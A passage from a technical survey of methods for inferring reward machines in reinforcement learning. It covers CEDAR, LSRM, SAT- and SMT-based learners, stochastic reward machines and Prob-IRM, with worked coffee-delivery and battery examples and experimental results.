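In a finite environment, that second kind of growth has a theoretical limit. If no two attainable runs conflict, a machine can predict every reward by tracking which combinations of cell and true machine state are compatible with the labels so far. For the office grid and a true machine with three states, however, this could take up to $2^{324}$ states.

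Verginis and colleagues therefore limit the number of states and the number of stored traces. When inference exceeds a limit, the agent continues with the last valid machine. Setting these limits requires a rough idea of how large the true machine is, and generous limits still allow long computations. The conflict test would detect the endless search before it started, but it would not help when the machine keeps growing without a conflict.

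A wrong label does harm only when it stops the labels from separating histories that the reward separates. In another of their examples, the task is to bring either coffee or water to the office, and the agent mistakes the water for coffee. Both drinks count equally, so a machine still predicts every reward correctly.

### How well the belief method worked

Verginis and colleagues tested the method on 75 house floor plans, with the task of visiting a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. They allowed at most four machine states and 20 stored traces. With belief updates, the agent inferred a reward machine in all 75 plans, in a median of 40,100 to 48,900 training steps depending on the sensor model. An agent that kept its random initial belief succeeded in only 63 plans, with a median of 189,900 steps. That median excludes the 12 plans on which inference took unreasonably long, so it understates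 how much training the agent without updates typically needed. On a harder task in seven plans, that agent never inferred a reward machine.

The agents learned the belief easily, replacing it between 1.6 and 6.6 times per run on average, and it settled long before the policy did. The SAT solver was a greater limitation, because inferring machines with more than seven states took too long on a laptop.

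These results depend on a correct sensor model. In every experiment, the simulated sensor's error rate was exactly the one the algorithm used. One version had a sensor that always reported the opposite of the truth, and it took a median of 776,000 steps on an office task, the same as a version with a perfect sensor. The algorithm's sensor model specified that the reports were inverted, so the algorithm could reverse them. The convergence theorem similarly assumes that all the labels are correct after some number of episodes. Verginis and colleagues leave the case of an incorrect sensor model to future work.

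The method also can't invent a predicate. If $c$ means "at a coffee machine", it is true at both the broken machine and the working one. More sensor readings would only make the agent more certain that $c$ is true, so the conflict between $t_2$ and $t_5$ would remain.

### CEDAR and its growing alphabet

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) describes a system that can add symbols after a failure. The system controls an agent in Minecraft and, unlike most of the learners above, uses no SAT solver. It learns DFAs through queries, as L\* does. A skill DFA accepts the sequences that accomplish a task, such as mining a diamond, and the agent follows the shortest path to an accepting state. A specification DFA accepts the sequences that respect a constraint, such as sleeping at night.

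Programmers have implemented 1,429 symbols for CEDAR. Nine are event predicates, and the rest include actions and objects. A language model selects a small alphabet for each task and then answers the membership queries. The learning algorithm tolerates some wrong answers, and execution results override them.

Each execution of a skill DFA tests it. Three kinds of failure produce a counterexample:

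| What happens | Label for the string |
|---|---|
| The DFA reaches an accepting state, but the task is not done | negative |
| Steps fail until no path to an accepting state is left | negative |
| A sequence that the DFA rejects turns out to work | positive |

In the second case, CEDAR temporarily disables the failed transition and looks for another path. It stores the trace only when it runs out of paths. The learner then adds the counterexample's prefixes to its table and looks for an ending that separates two sequences it had wrongly merged, as adding *o* separated $\varepsilon$ from *c* in the L\* example. It rebuilds the DFA from the table and never edits a transition directly.

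If CEDAR detects that a predicate is missing, it enlarges the alphabet and restarts the learner. It keeps the earlier answers and counterexamples for strings that are still valid over the larger alphabet, so it preserves more than the method of Verginis and colleagues does. Reusing this data needs care because a new symbol can change how an old run should be written. For example, if the new predicate is "the cup is empty", the trip to the broken machine is no longer written as *co*, so the learner should not put its old negative label back into the table under *co*.

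Chen and colleagues' pseudocode includes a check for missing predicates but doesn't define it. The conflict test would be a natural choice, because if the same string has both succeeded and failed, no DFA over the current alphabet can account for both results. But the algorithm as written keeps only one execution label per string and replaces it when a new counterexample arrives. With the two coffee machines, the label for *co* could switch back and forth between positive and negative. CEDAR would have to keep both labels to apply the test.

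Chen and colleagues describe only one repair of this kind, in a simulated household called iTHOR. The agent failed to cook a potato because of its camera's perspective. The failed run became a counterexample, and adding an action called LOOKUP repaired the DFA without further calls to the language model. The missing symbol was therefore an action the agent could take rather than a test on the environment's state. Four other household tasks worked without repair, and each task had only three runs, so the results show that the repair can work outside Minecraft but not how often it does.

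### Sleeping at night

The main comparison tests whether the agent follows a constraint while doing a task. The instruction was to make a diamond pickaxe and keep collecting diamonds, but to sleep at night. CEDAR combined a seven-state DFA for the task with a nine-state DFA for the constraint. The result has 17 reachable states and accepts exactly the strings that both DFAs accept, so the constraint applies at every step.

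Chen and colleagues compared CEDAR with Voyager and CodeAct, two agents that have a language model write programs. They also tested versions with an assertion that makes the agent sleep if it is night when a program hands back control. Each version had five runs:

| Agent | Found a diamond | Kept the constraint | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Voyager with assertion | 4 | 2 | 0 |
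| CodeAct | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeAct with assertion | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CEDAR | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The assertions helped less than they might have because a long program can run well into the night before it returns control. The difference between five successes and none is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 48 to 100 per cent for CEDAR and 0 to 52 per cent for each of the others.

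Chen and colleagues also leave unclear how much human help CEDAR had. They report that learning the nine-state sleep specification took eight counterexamples from a co-author, but that they used no human counterexamples in the comparisons with code-writing agents. The specification in those comparisons also has nine states. If it is the same DFA, CEDAR received corrections that the other agents did not.

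### Errors that execution doesn't reveal

All these repairs depend on the agent encountering its mistakes. To measure how often it does, Chen and colleagues damaged correct skill DFAs for 16 Minecraft items and checked whether simulated runs produced a counterexample. They did in 94 per cent of cases on average. Most items were above 95 per cent, but emerald ore was at only 49. Short counterexamples were easier to find than long ones, and Chen and colleagues expect errors that appear only late in a run to be the hardest to find.

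This experiment measures how often wrong DFAs over the right alphabet are discovered, so the 94 per cent doesn't apply to missing predicates. Those can be harder to find because the program that judges the outcome may leave out the same condition as the DFA. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the DFA can then reach an accepting state even though it omits part of the instruction, and that they haven't measured how often this happens. In the coffee task, if the program checks only whether the agent entered the office after visiting any coffee machine, it would count every trip to the broken one as a success, and CEDAR would never receive a counterexample.

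## Solving for event predicates and transitions together

CEDAR can add a predicate only if a programmer has already written it. A learner that starts from raw measurements, such as coordinates or a battery level, has to find its own predicates. The methods below solve for the predicates and transitions together, rather than choosing the predicates first, because a test like "battery below 20" is useful only if some transition depends on it.

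### Guards with blanks

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) drops the labelling function. A symbolic reward machine reads the environment state directly, and its transitions have guards such as "$x$ is at least 5 and less than 6". The paper's learner, LSRM, runs the same loop as JIRP but infers a symbolic reward machine from the counterexamples.

In the simpler version of LSRM, the user supplies a list of possible guards, while in the harder version they supply only a template with blanks that an SMT solver fills in. Krug and Neider's template is a box with a lower and an upper bound for each state variable, plus a true/false variable that sets whether the template means inside or outside the box. Each machine state $p$ has a fixed number $f$ of these templates, $\psi^p_1,\ldots,\psi^p_f$, each with its own bounds.

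For a counterexample $e$, let $s_{e,t}$ be the environment state after $t$ steps and $r_{e,t}$ the reward for step $t$. Besides the bounds, the formula has three kinds of unknowns:

- $x(e,t,p)$ is true if the machine is in state $p$ after $t$ steps of $e$;
- $d(p,i,q)$ is true if guard $i$ of state $p$ leads to state $q$;
- $o(p,i)$ is a number, the reward that the machine outputs when it uses guard $i$ in state $p$.

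With $\varphi^p_i$ for the finished guard, the constraints are:

| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Every run starts in $u_0$ | $x(e,0,u_0)$ |
| The machine is in exactly one state at a time | $x(e,t,u_0)\lor\cdots\lor x(e,t,u_{k-1})$, and $\lnot x(e,t,p)\lor\lnot x(e,t,q)$ whenever $p\neq q$ |
| A guard leads to at most one state | $\lnot d(p,i,q)\lor\lnot d(p,i,q')$ whenever $q\neq q'$ |
| Runs follow the guards, and rewards match | $x(e,t,p)\land d(p,i,q)\land\varphi^p_i(s_{e,t+1})\rightarrow x(e,t+1,q)\land o(p,i)=r_{e,t+1}$ |
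| Some transition covers every recorded step | $x(e,t,p)\land d(p,i,q)\land\varphi^p_i(s_{e,t+1})$ for at least one choice of $p$, $i$ and $q$ |

The program inserts the recorded measurements before it calls the solver, so each recorded value becomes part of an inequality with an unknown bound. For example, if the battery was at 25 and the guard is "battery below $\theta$", the expression $\varphi^p_i(s_{e,t+1})$ becomes $25<\theta$.

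Two boxes of the same machine state might overlap, and the machine would then have two transitions to choose from. A constraint that forbids overlaps directly would have to cover all possible environment states, which slows the solver down badly. Krug and Neider avoid this by defining each guard as its own template and the negation of all the others:

$$\varphi^p_i=\psi^p_i\land\bigwedge_{j\neq i}\lnot\psi^p_j.$$

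No two of these guards can hold at once, but there may be environment states where none of them holds. After solving, the program therefore adds a transition for those states that stays in the same machine state and gives no reward. The stored runs never use this transition because the last constraint in the table already assigns a different transition to each of their steps.

### Five counterexamples from a battery

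Suppose a robot reads its battery level once an hour. It earns a reward of 1 at the first reading of 80 or more after a reading below 20, and can earn it again after another reading below 20. For simplicity, each machine state $p$ has a single threshold $\theta_p$, with one guard for readings below it and one for all other readings. The first hypothesis machine has one state and never gives a reward.

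| Readings | Rewards | Predicted | Change to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 90 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | reward readings of 50 or more |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | raise the threshold to 75 |
| 90 | 0 | 1 | add a second state |
| 10, 90, 90 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | redirect a transition from $u_1$ to $u_0$ |
| 25, 90 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | lower $\theta_0$ from 30 to 15 |

The first run requires $10<\theta_0\leq 90$, and the solver happens to choose 50. The second narrows the range to $60<\theta_0\leq 90$, so raising the threshold is enough.

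No threshold lets a one-state machine fit the third run, because a reading of 90 earned 1 in the first run and 0 in this one, and a single state always gives the same reward for the same reading. With two states, $u_0$ gives no reward at 90, so the reading of 10 in the first run must have taken the machine to $u_1$. Suppose the solver sets $\theta_0=30$, with lower readings leading to $u_1$, and keeps the machine in $u_1$ after a 90 is rewarded there.

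The fourth run contains two readings of 90 in a row, and only the first earns a reward. The readings are equal, so a new threshold can't separate them. The machine must return to $u_0$ after the first reading.

In the fifth run, a reading of 25 comes before the 90, and the robot earns nothing. A reading of 10 must lead to $u_1$ and a reading of 25 must keep the machine in $u_0$, so $10<\theta_0\leq 25$. The true value, 20, lies in this range, but the solver can't distinguish it from 15 until the robot records a reading between the two.

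LSRM's solver works on the whole formula each time, without a separate step that decides what kind of repair to make. LSRM adds a state only when no combination of thresholds, transitions and rewards fits.

### What the consistency result covers

Krug and Neider proved that the formula has a solution exactly when a consistent machine with the given number of states and guards exists. They also proved that LSRM converges in the limit to a machine with the right rewards on all attainable runs if the templates can express the true guards and the agent observes every sequence of environment states infinitely often. Under these conditions, LSRM converges to an optimal policy in a finite environment.

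The second condition is much harder to meet in a continuous environment. One exact sequence of real-valued measurements usually has probability zero, so the agent can't expect to see it even once. The argument that JIRP has only finitely many machines to try also fails, because there are infinitely many thresholds. If battery readings can be any real number, new runs might keep narrowing the range around 20 forever. The errors would still become rare, since only readings inside the remaining range could reveal them.

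The first condition also covers the number of guards. Suppose first readings of 10, 50 and 90 earn rewards of 0, 1 and 0. No machine with one threshold per state fits, however many states it has, because every run reads its first value in $u_0$. A box from 40 to 60 would fit. If a user sets $f$ too low, the search may therefore add states forever. Krug and Neider mention raising $f$ together with the number of states, but they fixed $f$ in their experiments because fixing it is faster.

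The experiments used a 15 by 11 office grid, a continuous version of the same office, and a car that must climb one hill, nearly stop in the valley and then climb the opposite hill. In one office task, the robot earns a reward of 1 for visiting the first room, 2 for then visiting the second, and 10 for returning to its start.

Krug and Neider compared two kinds of agent that were given the correct machine, one with a labelling function and the other with guards over coordinates. As they had expected, the two kinds got identical results with the same random seeds, because both perform the same updates. Guards can therefore replace labels without loss, at least when the agent does not have to learn its machine.

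LSRM was given neither labels nor a reward machine, yet it reached the best possible score on both tasks in the discrete office. In the continuous environments, it did well but not optimally. Agents given the correct machine also fell short there, so the shortfall is not evidence against the learned machines. In one continuous task, set in a room one unit wide, the bounds of a learned guard were off by at most about 0.002.

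The experiments show that LSRM can learn the guards. They don't show how many extra runs or how much extra solver time this takes, because they don't compare LSRM with a learner such as JIRP, which is given the labels but not the machine.

### Labels from raw trajectories

LSRM still needs rewards, but the method in Shehab and colleagues' 2026 paper needs neither rewards nor labels. Their learner receives the environment states that an expert passes through and the probability that the expert takes each action after each history. As in their method with known labels, two histories must lead to different machine states if the expert then acts differently in the same environment state. But here a history $\tau$ is a sequence of environment states, and the learner isn't given the labels that the machine read along the way.

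Let $\lambda(s,\ell)$ be true if environment state $s$ has label $\ell$, with exactly one label per state. In terms of the run variables from the earlier formula, a step into $s$ gives the constraint

$$x(\tau,p)\land\lambda(s,\ell)\land d(p,\ell,q)\rightarrow x(\tau s,q).$$

Each pair of histories with different behavior adds the same clauses as before. The solver can satisfy them by changing the cell labels, the transitions or both.

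The three-cell coffee task has cells 1 (coffee), 2 (middle) and 3 (office). The expert starts in cell 2. It moves left with probability 40 per cent after the history 2, 1, 2 and 56 per cent after 2, 3, 2. If cells 1 and 3 had the same label, the two histories would have the same label sequence and lead to the same machine state. Because the probabilities differ, the two cells must have different labels, whatever the transitions are. This argument works like the conflict test, with actions in place of rewards.

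Showing that the middle cell needs its own label takes more evidence. If it shared a label with the coffee station or the office, a three-state machine could still fit some of the pairs, but none fits once the learner has compared all histories of up to seven cells.

In general, a history length of $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ is sufficient, as with known labels. The environment state determines the label in each machine, so unknown labels don't add to the combinations of states counted in the proof.

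### Choosing which histories to ask about

For a patrol of four rooms on a 4 by 4 grid, the bound is 256, but histories of length nine were enough. They left 36 solutions, all of them the true machine and the true grouping of cells under different names. There are 36 because the three non-initial machine states can be numbered in six ways, and for each of these, the three labels not used on the first cell can be named in six ways.

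Even at length nine, there are 382,000 histories and 414 million pairs of histories after which the expert acts differently. Shehab and colleagues gave the solver a random sample of about 80,000 pairs, 5,000 for each final cell. This was enough, so nearly all the other pairs were redundant.

The active version looks for useful pairs without listing all the others. It first solves the formula for short histories. In the patrol task it started at length six, which left 1,152 candidate solutions. It then repeats these steps, with histories that are one cell longer each time:

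1. Draw a sample of the candidates, for example 200.
2. For each sampled candidate, search for pairs of histories that end in the same cell and, according to that candidate, in the same machine state.
3. Count how many of the sampled candidates merge each pair in this way. The best pairs divide the sample in half.
4. Query the expert's action probabilities for the 250 best pairs, and add a constraint for each pair where they differ.

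Suppose 100 of the 200 candidates send two histories to the same machine state. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, all 100 are wrong. If it acts the same way, the query rules out no candidates, because an expert may behave identically in two different machine states. An even split therefore makes a query promising but doesn't guarantee that it will rule out half the candidates.

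The table compares the two versions on the patrol task. The times are averages over ten trials.

| | All histories | Active version |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs with different behavior | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find the pairs | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Solver time | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
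| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The active version needed far less data but only halved the total time. The initial problem with histories of length six took 2,350 of the 2,417 seconds of solver time. The queries added little solver time, but finding good ones took almost 19 minutes.

By length 13, 29 of 30 trials with 200 sampled candidates had reached the 36 correct solutions, as had 25 trials with 100 candidates. Random queries still left 378 candidates on average. The difference was larger in a warehouse task, where the robot must carry goods between two cells and avoid a danger zone. All 15 trials with 100 candidates succeeded by length 12, but random queries had found no useful constraints by length 20.

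All these results use exact action probabilities and a small grid. The active version also needs an expert that can report its action probabilities after any chosen history. A simulated expert can do this, but a set of recordings provides data only for the histories it contains.

### Finding events in video

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, find events without a solver in video of a simulated robot arm moving blocks. A pretrained image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups frames with similar numbers. Baert and colleagues assume that demonstrations contain more frames of a completed subgoal than of anything in between, so each dense group should correspond to a subgoal. The most typical frame of each group becomes its prototype, and the subgoal's event predicate is true if the current frame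 is within a certain distance of that prototype.

The reward machine then has one state per prototype, and a transition wherever a demonstration went from one prototype to another. A person can check the predicates by looking at the prototype images. In five tasks with two or three blocks, the method produced the correct machine using between one and six demonstrations. Placing three blocks took six demonstrations, one for each possible order.

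Agents that trained with these machines mostly did about as well as agents with the true machine and exact block positions. They earned less reward when stacking three blocks. Sometimes a block was in the right place but the frame didn't match the prototype closely enough, and the agent was stuck in one machine state until the episode ended.

The method works from images, but it lacks the guarantees of the SAT approach. It doesn't check the machine against rewards or search for the smallest one. Its predicates also depend on settings that Baert and colleagues tuned for each task, such as the number of similar frames needed to form a group, which ranged from 15 to 110.

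The machine's memory is also very limited, because its state is always the last prototype it recognised. This is enough for the blocks task, since a picture of the table shows which blocks are already in place. But in the coffee task, entering the office would always lead to the same state, whether or not the agent had fetched coffee.

### Training the machine by gradient descent

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, replace every yes-or-no choice with probabilities that gradient descent can adjust. A neural network takes the environment state, which may be an image, and outputs a probability $\tilde p_{t,j}$ for each symbol $j$. A matrix $T_j$ contains the probabilities of moving between machine states on that symbol, and a matrix $R$ the probabilities of each reward in each machine state. If $\tilde q_t$ lists the probabilities of the machine states after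 step $t$, then

$$\tilde q_t=\sum_j \tilde p_{t,j}\,\tilde q_{t-1}T_j,\qquad \tilde r_t=\tilde q_t R.$$

Suppose the network gives a cell a 90 per cent probability of being the coffee station, and everything else about the reward machine is certain. After the agent visits that cell, the machine is in $u_1$ with probability 0.9, so at the office it predicts a reward with probability 0.9. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the reward the agent receives. It is about 0.1 if the reward arrives and 2.3 if it doesn't. In the second case, gradient descent adjusts the network, the transitions and the rewards at the same time.

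This approach needs no templates, and it works on images as well as coordinates. Dewidar and Umili tested it on eight navigation tasks, where it generally earned more reward than an agent with an ordinary recurrent neural network. The gap was widest in tasks with cells that the agent had to avoid, probably because mistakes in those tasks lead to an immediate penalty.

But gradient descent can stop at a machine that contradicts the recorded rewards, and it can't prove that no smaller machine fits. The user must also choose how many states and symbols to use. Agents earned about the same reward with 5-state and 30-state machines, so the method does not favor small machines. Dewidar and Umili set the number of symbols to the true value, five, which a user would not normally know. They report only the rewards the agents earned, which are weak evidence about whether the learned symbols and transitions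 match the true ones.

### What else fits the data

Predicates can be ambiguous even when the learner knows the machine. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) studied this case in *Neural Reward Machines*, using tasks that Dewidar and Umili later reused. With five symbols, there are $5^5=3{,}125$ ways to keep each symbol or replace it with another. Umili and colleagues counted those that leave the reward unchanged on every possible sequence. Including the correct assignment, the average was 27 in tasks that only require visits and 6 in tasks that also forbid some cells.

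Many of these replacements are harmless. If the task is to visit *a* and then *b*, 27 of them fit, and all identify *a* and *b* correctly, mixing up only the three symbols that don't matter. If the agent may visit *a* and *b* in either order, 54 fit, and half of those swap *a* and *b*.

When the transitions are also unknown, a learner can swap any two predicates and change the transitions to match without affecting the rewards the machine predicts. A person therefore has to look at where a predicate is true to find out what it means. The search space also grows. In the patrol task, four machine states and four labels allow about 4.3 billion transition tables, and the 16 cells allow the same number of labellings, which makes about $1.8\times10^{19}$ combinations.

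Learned predicates can be wrong in more than their names. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A learner can use its "red light" predicate for both and still predict every stop correctly. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the predicates with a new rule, such as one that lets the car drive on in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road. Labelling some examples by hand would help prevent this. Parac and Ardon mention that Ground-Compose-Reinforce learns its labelling function from trajectories, but it needs manual labels.

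The preference for few states can also lead to wrong predicates, because LSRM counts states but doesn't penalize contrived guards. If the battery in the third run had been at 85 instead of 90, one state would still have been enough, with a threshold between 85 and 90. The solver would have used that threshold to account for the missing reward, although the actual reason was that the battery had not been low beforehand.

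A stricter template would have prevented this. If thresholds had to be multiples of 20, none would lie between 85 and 90, so the solver would have added the second state immediately. The true thresholds, 20 and 80, would still have been available. Multiples of 50 would have been too coarse, because readings of 10 and 25 would then always lead to the same machine state, and no machine of any size could fit both the first run and the fifth.

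## Traces with noisy rewards or labels

So far, the learners that use rewards have had to reproduce every recorded reward exactly, or at least every recorded outcome. A single faulty recording can make the formula unsatisfiable or give the machine extra states that only reproduce the fault.

### One flipped reward

Take five correctly recorded traces from the coffee task: *oo* (rewards 0, 0), *coo* (0, 1, 0), *coco* (0, 1, 0, 0), *oco* (0, 0, 1) and *occo* (0, 0, 0, 1). The agent then produces *cco*, which should earn 0, 0, 1, but a fault in the reward signal turns the last reward into 0. With the correct reward, three states would fit all six traces. With the wrong one, the smallest consistent machine has five:

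| State | On $c$ | On $o$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (initial) | go to $u_1$, reward 0 | go to $u_3$, reward 0 |
| $u_1$ | go to $u_2$, reward 0 | go to $u_2$, reward 1 |
| $u_2$ | stay in $u_2$, reward 0 | stay in $u_2$, reward 0 |
| $u_3$ | go to $u_4$, reward 0 | stay in $u_3$, reward 0 |
| $u_4$ | stay in $u_4$, reward 0 | go to $u_2$, reward 1 |

In this machine, a second coffee spoils the delivery unless the agent visited the office before its first coffee. The machine needs the two extra states to record that early office visit, because *cco* and *occo* now end in different rewards.

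If the agent later repeats *cco* and receives the correct reward, the two recordings conflict and no machine of any size fits both. A systematically wrong predicate can also cause conflicts, but a random error usually disappears when the agent repeats the run. Even rare random errors matter. If each reward has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a sample of 200 rewards has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

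### Rewards that vary within known limits

Some rewards vary from run to run. If a delivery earns between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on how much coffee is left in the cup, two runs with the labels *co* will almost certainly conflict because their rewards differ. In work first published in 2022, Corazza and colleagues handle this with stochastic reward machines, which give each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. The moves between states are still deterministic.

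The agent doesn't need the whole distribution. If two stochastic reward machines have the same expected reward at every step of every label sequence, they lead to the same optimal policy. The learner therefore only looks for a mean $m(p,\ell)$ for each state and label. It has to know a noise limit $\Delta$ in advance, which is half the width of the widest distribution (0.2 in the example). The SMT formula keeps the variables for transitions and runs, and its output constraint becomes

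$$x(w,p)\rightarrow|m(p,\ell)-r|\leq\Delta.$$

Deliveries that earn 0.85 and 1.15 are both consistent with any mean from 0.95 to 1.05, so they no longer conflict. An office visit without coffee earns 0, which requires a mean between −0.2 and 0.2. The two ranges don't overlap, so the machine still needs separate states for having coffee and not having it.

This works only if the noise doesn't hide differences in mean reward, so Corazza and colleagues assume that two reward distributions have the same mean whenever both fit into one interval of width $2\Delta$. If a delivery could earn anything between 0 and 2, $\Delta$ would be 1 and the assumption would fail. A one-state machine that predicts 1 for every office visit, with or without coffee, would then be consistent with every trace.

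The flipped reward in *cco* violates the assumption too. If a delivery usually earns 1 and occasionally 0, $\Delta$ must be at least 0.5, and a one-state machine that predicts 0.5 for every office visit fits all the traces. So the method can handle a moderate error in every reward but not a rare large one. If $\Delta$ is too low, noisy rewards conflict again, as deliveries that earn 0.82 and 1.18 would with $\Delta = 0.15$.

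### Correcting the means before the structure

Corazza and colleagues tested averaging as a baseline for handling noise. Whenever the agent finds a counterexample, it repeats the same trajectory until it has enough samples, averages the rewards and passes the averages to the method of Xu and colleagues. This requires many extra episodes, and sometimes the agent can't repeat a trajectory at will. For example, if it slips on one step in ten, it completes a given 20-step route in only 12 per cent of attempts.

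Their main algorithm, SRMI, uses each counterexample immediately. It first checks whether changing only the means would make the current machine consistent, and it searches for a new structure only if that fails. The check passes if, on each transition, the highest and lowest rewards in the stored counterexamples differ by at most $2\Delta$.

Suppose the current machine has two states, rewards every office visit after the first coffee, and predicts a mean of 0.85 from one stored delivery. A second delivery earns 1.15, which is 0.3 away from the prediction. SRMI resolves this counterexample by raising the mean to 1. Then the agent produces *coo* with rewards 0, 1.1, 0. No mean is within 0.2 of both 1.15 and 0, so this time SRMI calls the SMT solver and infers a machine with different transitions.

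After either kind of repair, SRMI re-estimates all the means from every recorded trace, skipping those inconsistent with the new machine. It estimates each mean as the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards, because the average can be further from a reward than the tolerance allows. For example, with a tolerance of 0.2 and rewards of 0.8, 1.15, 1.18 and 1.2, the average of 1.08 is too far from 0.8, while the midpoint of 1 is within 0.2 of all four. If the noise is symmetric, the midpoint also approaches the true mean. For asymmetric noise, a variant uses midpoints to detect counterexamples and averages to train the agent.

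Corazza and colleagues proved that SRMI converges in the limit to a machine with the correct expected rewards, and so to an optimal policy, if their assumption holds and the agent keeps exploring. As with JIRP, the machine's structure eventually stops changing, but the estimated means keep improving. For example, if the estimated mean of the widest distribution is slightly too low, a reward near the top of its range will eventually differ from it by more than the tolerance and trigger a new estimate. If the user sets $\Delta$ higher than necessary, a small error in a mean may never produce a counterexample.

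They compared the methods over ten runs in each of two simulated environments. In the first, the agent must fetch equipment, dig up gold or platinum and sell it at fluctuating prices. SRMI reached an optimal policy sooner than the baseline, which repeated each counterexample 20 times. JIRP inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. In the second, the agent must plant, water, harvest and sell a crop. Each environment step is its own label, so the agent rarely sees the same sequence twice. The baseline got stuck trying to collect five samples of one trajectory, but SRMI again learned an optimal policy. Without noise, all three methods did equally well, so the tolerance did not visibly hurt performance.

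### Turning uncertain labels into weighted examples

An error in a label changes the sequence that the machine reads, so a tolerance on the rewards doesn't help. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM for this case, and Parać and colleagues extended it in 2026. Prob-IRM builds on ISA, so it learns from the outcome of each trace. It assumes that the outcomes are correct and only the event detectors make errors.

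Even an accurate detector can leave a lot of doubt about whether a rare event occurred. Suppose a coffee detector is right 99 per cent of the time, both when coffee is present and when it isn't, and 2 of the 108 cells have coffee. By Bayes' rule, the probability that coffee is present when the detector reports it is only 65 per cent, because the many cells without coffee produce a substantial share of the detections.

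Prob-IRM turns these probabilities into definite traces by sampling. For each step and each event predicate, it draws true or false with the given probability. It then removes empty labels and merges repeated ones, so it treats *cco* and *co* as the same sequence. The 2026 version draws ten samples from each recorded trace.

For example, a successful run of five steps might have a 0.9 probability of coffee at the second and third steps, a 0.9 probability of the office at the last step, and probabilities of 0.01 everywhere else. About 86 per cent of the samples are then *co*, and about 10 per cent miss the office and are *c*. If ten samples give nine copies of *co* and one of *c*, the learner has one example in which coffee alone achieves the goal, because the run was successful. The 2026 version also adds the prefixes of successful samples as unfinished traces, so it has nine examples in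 which *c* is unfinished, and no machine can be consistent with both labels for *c*.

Each sample adds 1 to the penalty for violating its example, so violating the wrong example costs 1 and violating the right one costs 9. ILASP looks for the machine that minimises

$$\text{length of the rules}+\text{total penalty of the violated examples}.$$

In one setting from the 2026 paper, each transition adds 2 to the length and each condition in its guard adds 1. A new transition with one condition therefore adds 3 to the length, and ILASP includes it only if doing so reduces the penalties by at least 3.

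Both versions also reweight the examples so that a common outcome doesn't dominate a rare one. An agent that moves at random reaches far more dead ends than goals. When Parac and colleagues turned off the reweighting, the first machines encoded only what to avoid.

Penalties also change how the learner chooses the number of states. When the machine must fit every trace, an unsatisfiable formula shows that it needs another state. Penalties remove this signal because even the smallest machine is a valid solution, with a penalty for each trace it doesn't fit. Prob-IRM therefore allows up to ten states from the start and relies on the rule length to keep the machine small.

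### Acting and relearning under uncertainty

The agent can't be sure which state the machine is in, so it tracks a probability for each state. After one coffee detection with probability 0.65, the coffee machine is in $u_1$ with probability about 0.65 and in $u_0$ with probability about 0.35. The 2026 version gives these probabilities to a neural network that chooses the actions.

A single trace also cannot definitely contradict the machine. At the end of each episode, Prob-IRM computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine assigned to the actual outcome, and it relearns the machine when the average of these values exceeds a threshold. The 2026 version sets the threshold at 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 55 per cent for the actual outcome. The 2024 paper states this test the wrong way round, with relearning when the average is low. In the 2026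 version, a new machine replaces the old one only if it has a better ILASP score.

Tracking probabilities has a weakness when the agent stays in one place, because the calculation treats each repeated reading as independent evidence. If the agent walks into a wall beside the coffee cell and receives the same 65 per cent reading three times, the probability of $u_1$ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the agent has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues report that this made little practical difference in their experiments.

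### Why the newer version generates its own traces

A well-trained agent hardly ever enters the office without coffee, so *o* makes up a smaller and smaller share of the sample. ISA has to satisfy every example exactly, so a single *o* would constrain the machine permanently. In Prob-IRM, the penalty for *o* shrinks until ILASP can ignore the example.

The 2026 version therefore generates additional traces from the current machine. It lists every path from the initial state to the accepting or rejecting state, takes all subsequences of the guards on each path, and runs them through the machine to find their outcomes. In the coffee task, the path through $c$ and $o$ gives the goal trace *co* and the unfinished traces *c* and *o*. Each generated trace counts a quarter as much as a recorded one.

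In a task where the agent had to touch four moving balls in a given order, these extra traces made training converge much faster when detections were 80 per cent accurate. The risk is that a wrong machine generates traces that support its own mistakes. The lower weight limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

### How performance changes with the noise level

The table gives the 2026 results. Only the detector for the first event the task requires is noisy, except in the second task, where both the coffee and mail detectors are. The percentages in the headings are the probabilities that a detection is right. The last three columns show the average share of training time that ILASP took.

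| Task | Performance | 100% | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | as good as a hand-written machine | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Deliver coffee and mail | as good as a hand-written machine | 0.02% | 0.21% | 0.31% |
| Visit four places in order | reliable at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | 0.18% | 1.75% | 27.14% |
| Touch three balls in order | close to a hand-written machine | 0.05% | 0.23% | 2.40% |
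| Touch three balls, partly ordered | as good as a hand-written machine | 1.38% | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Touch four balls in order | solved at all three levels | 3.90% | 2.99% | 5.83% |

ISA did well on most of these tasks without noise but much worse with noise. A neural network with its own memory solved none of the office tasks at any noise level. It solved both three-ball tasks, but more slowly than Prob-IRM.

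Parać and colleagues tested lower accuracies in 2024. When only the coffee detector was noisy, their agents still learned to deliver coffee even with half of its detections wrong. When all the relevant detectors were that noisy, the program didn't finish within 24 hours. They put the practical limit at about 75 per cent accuracy.

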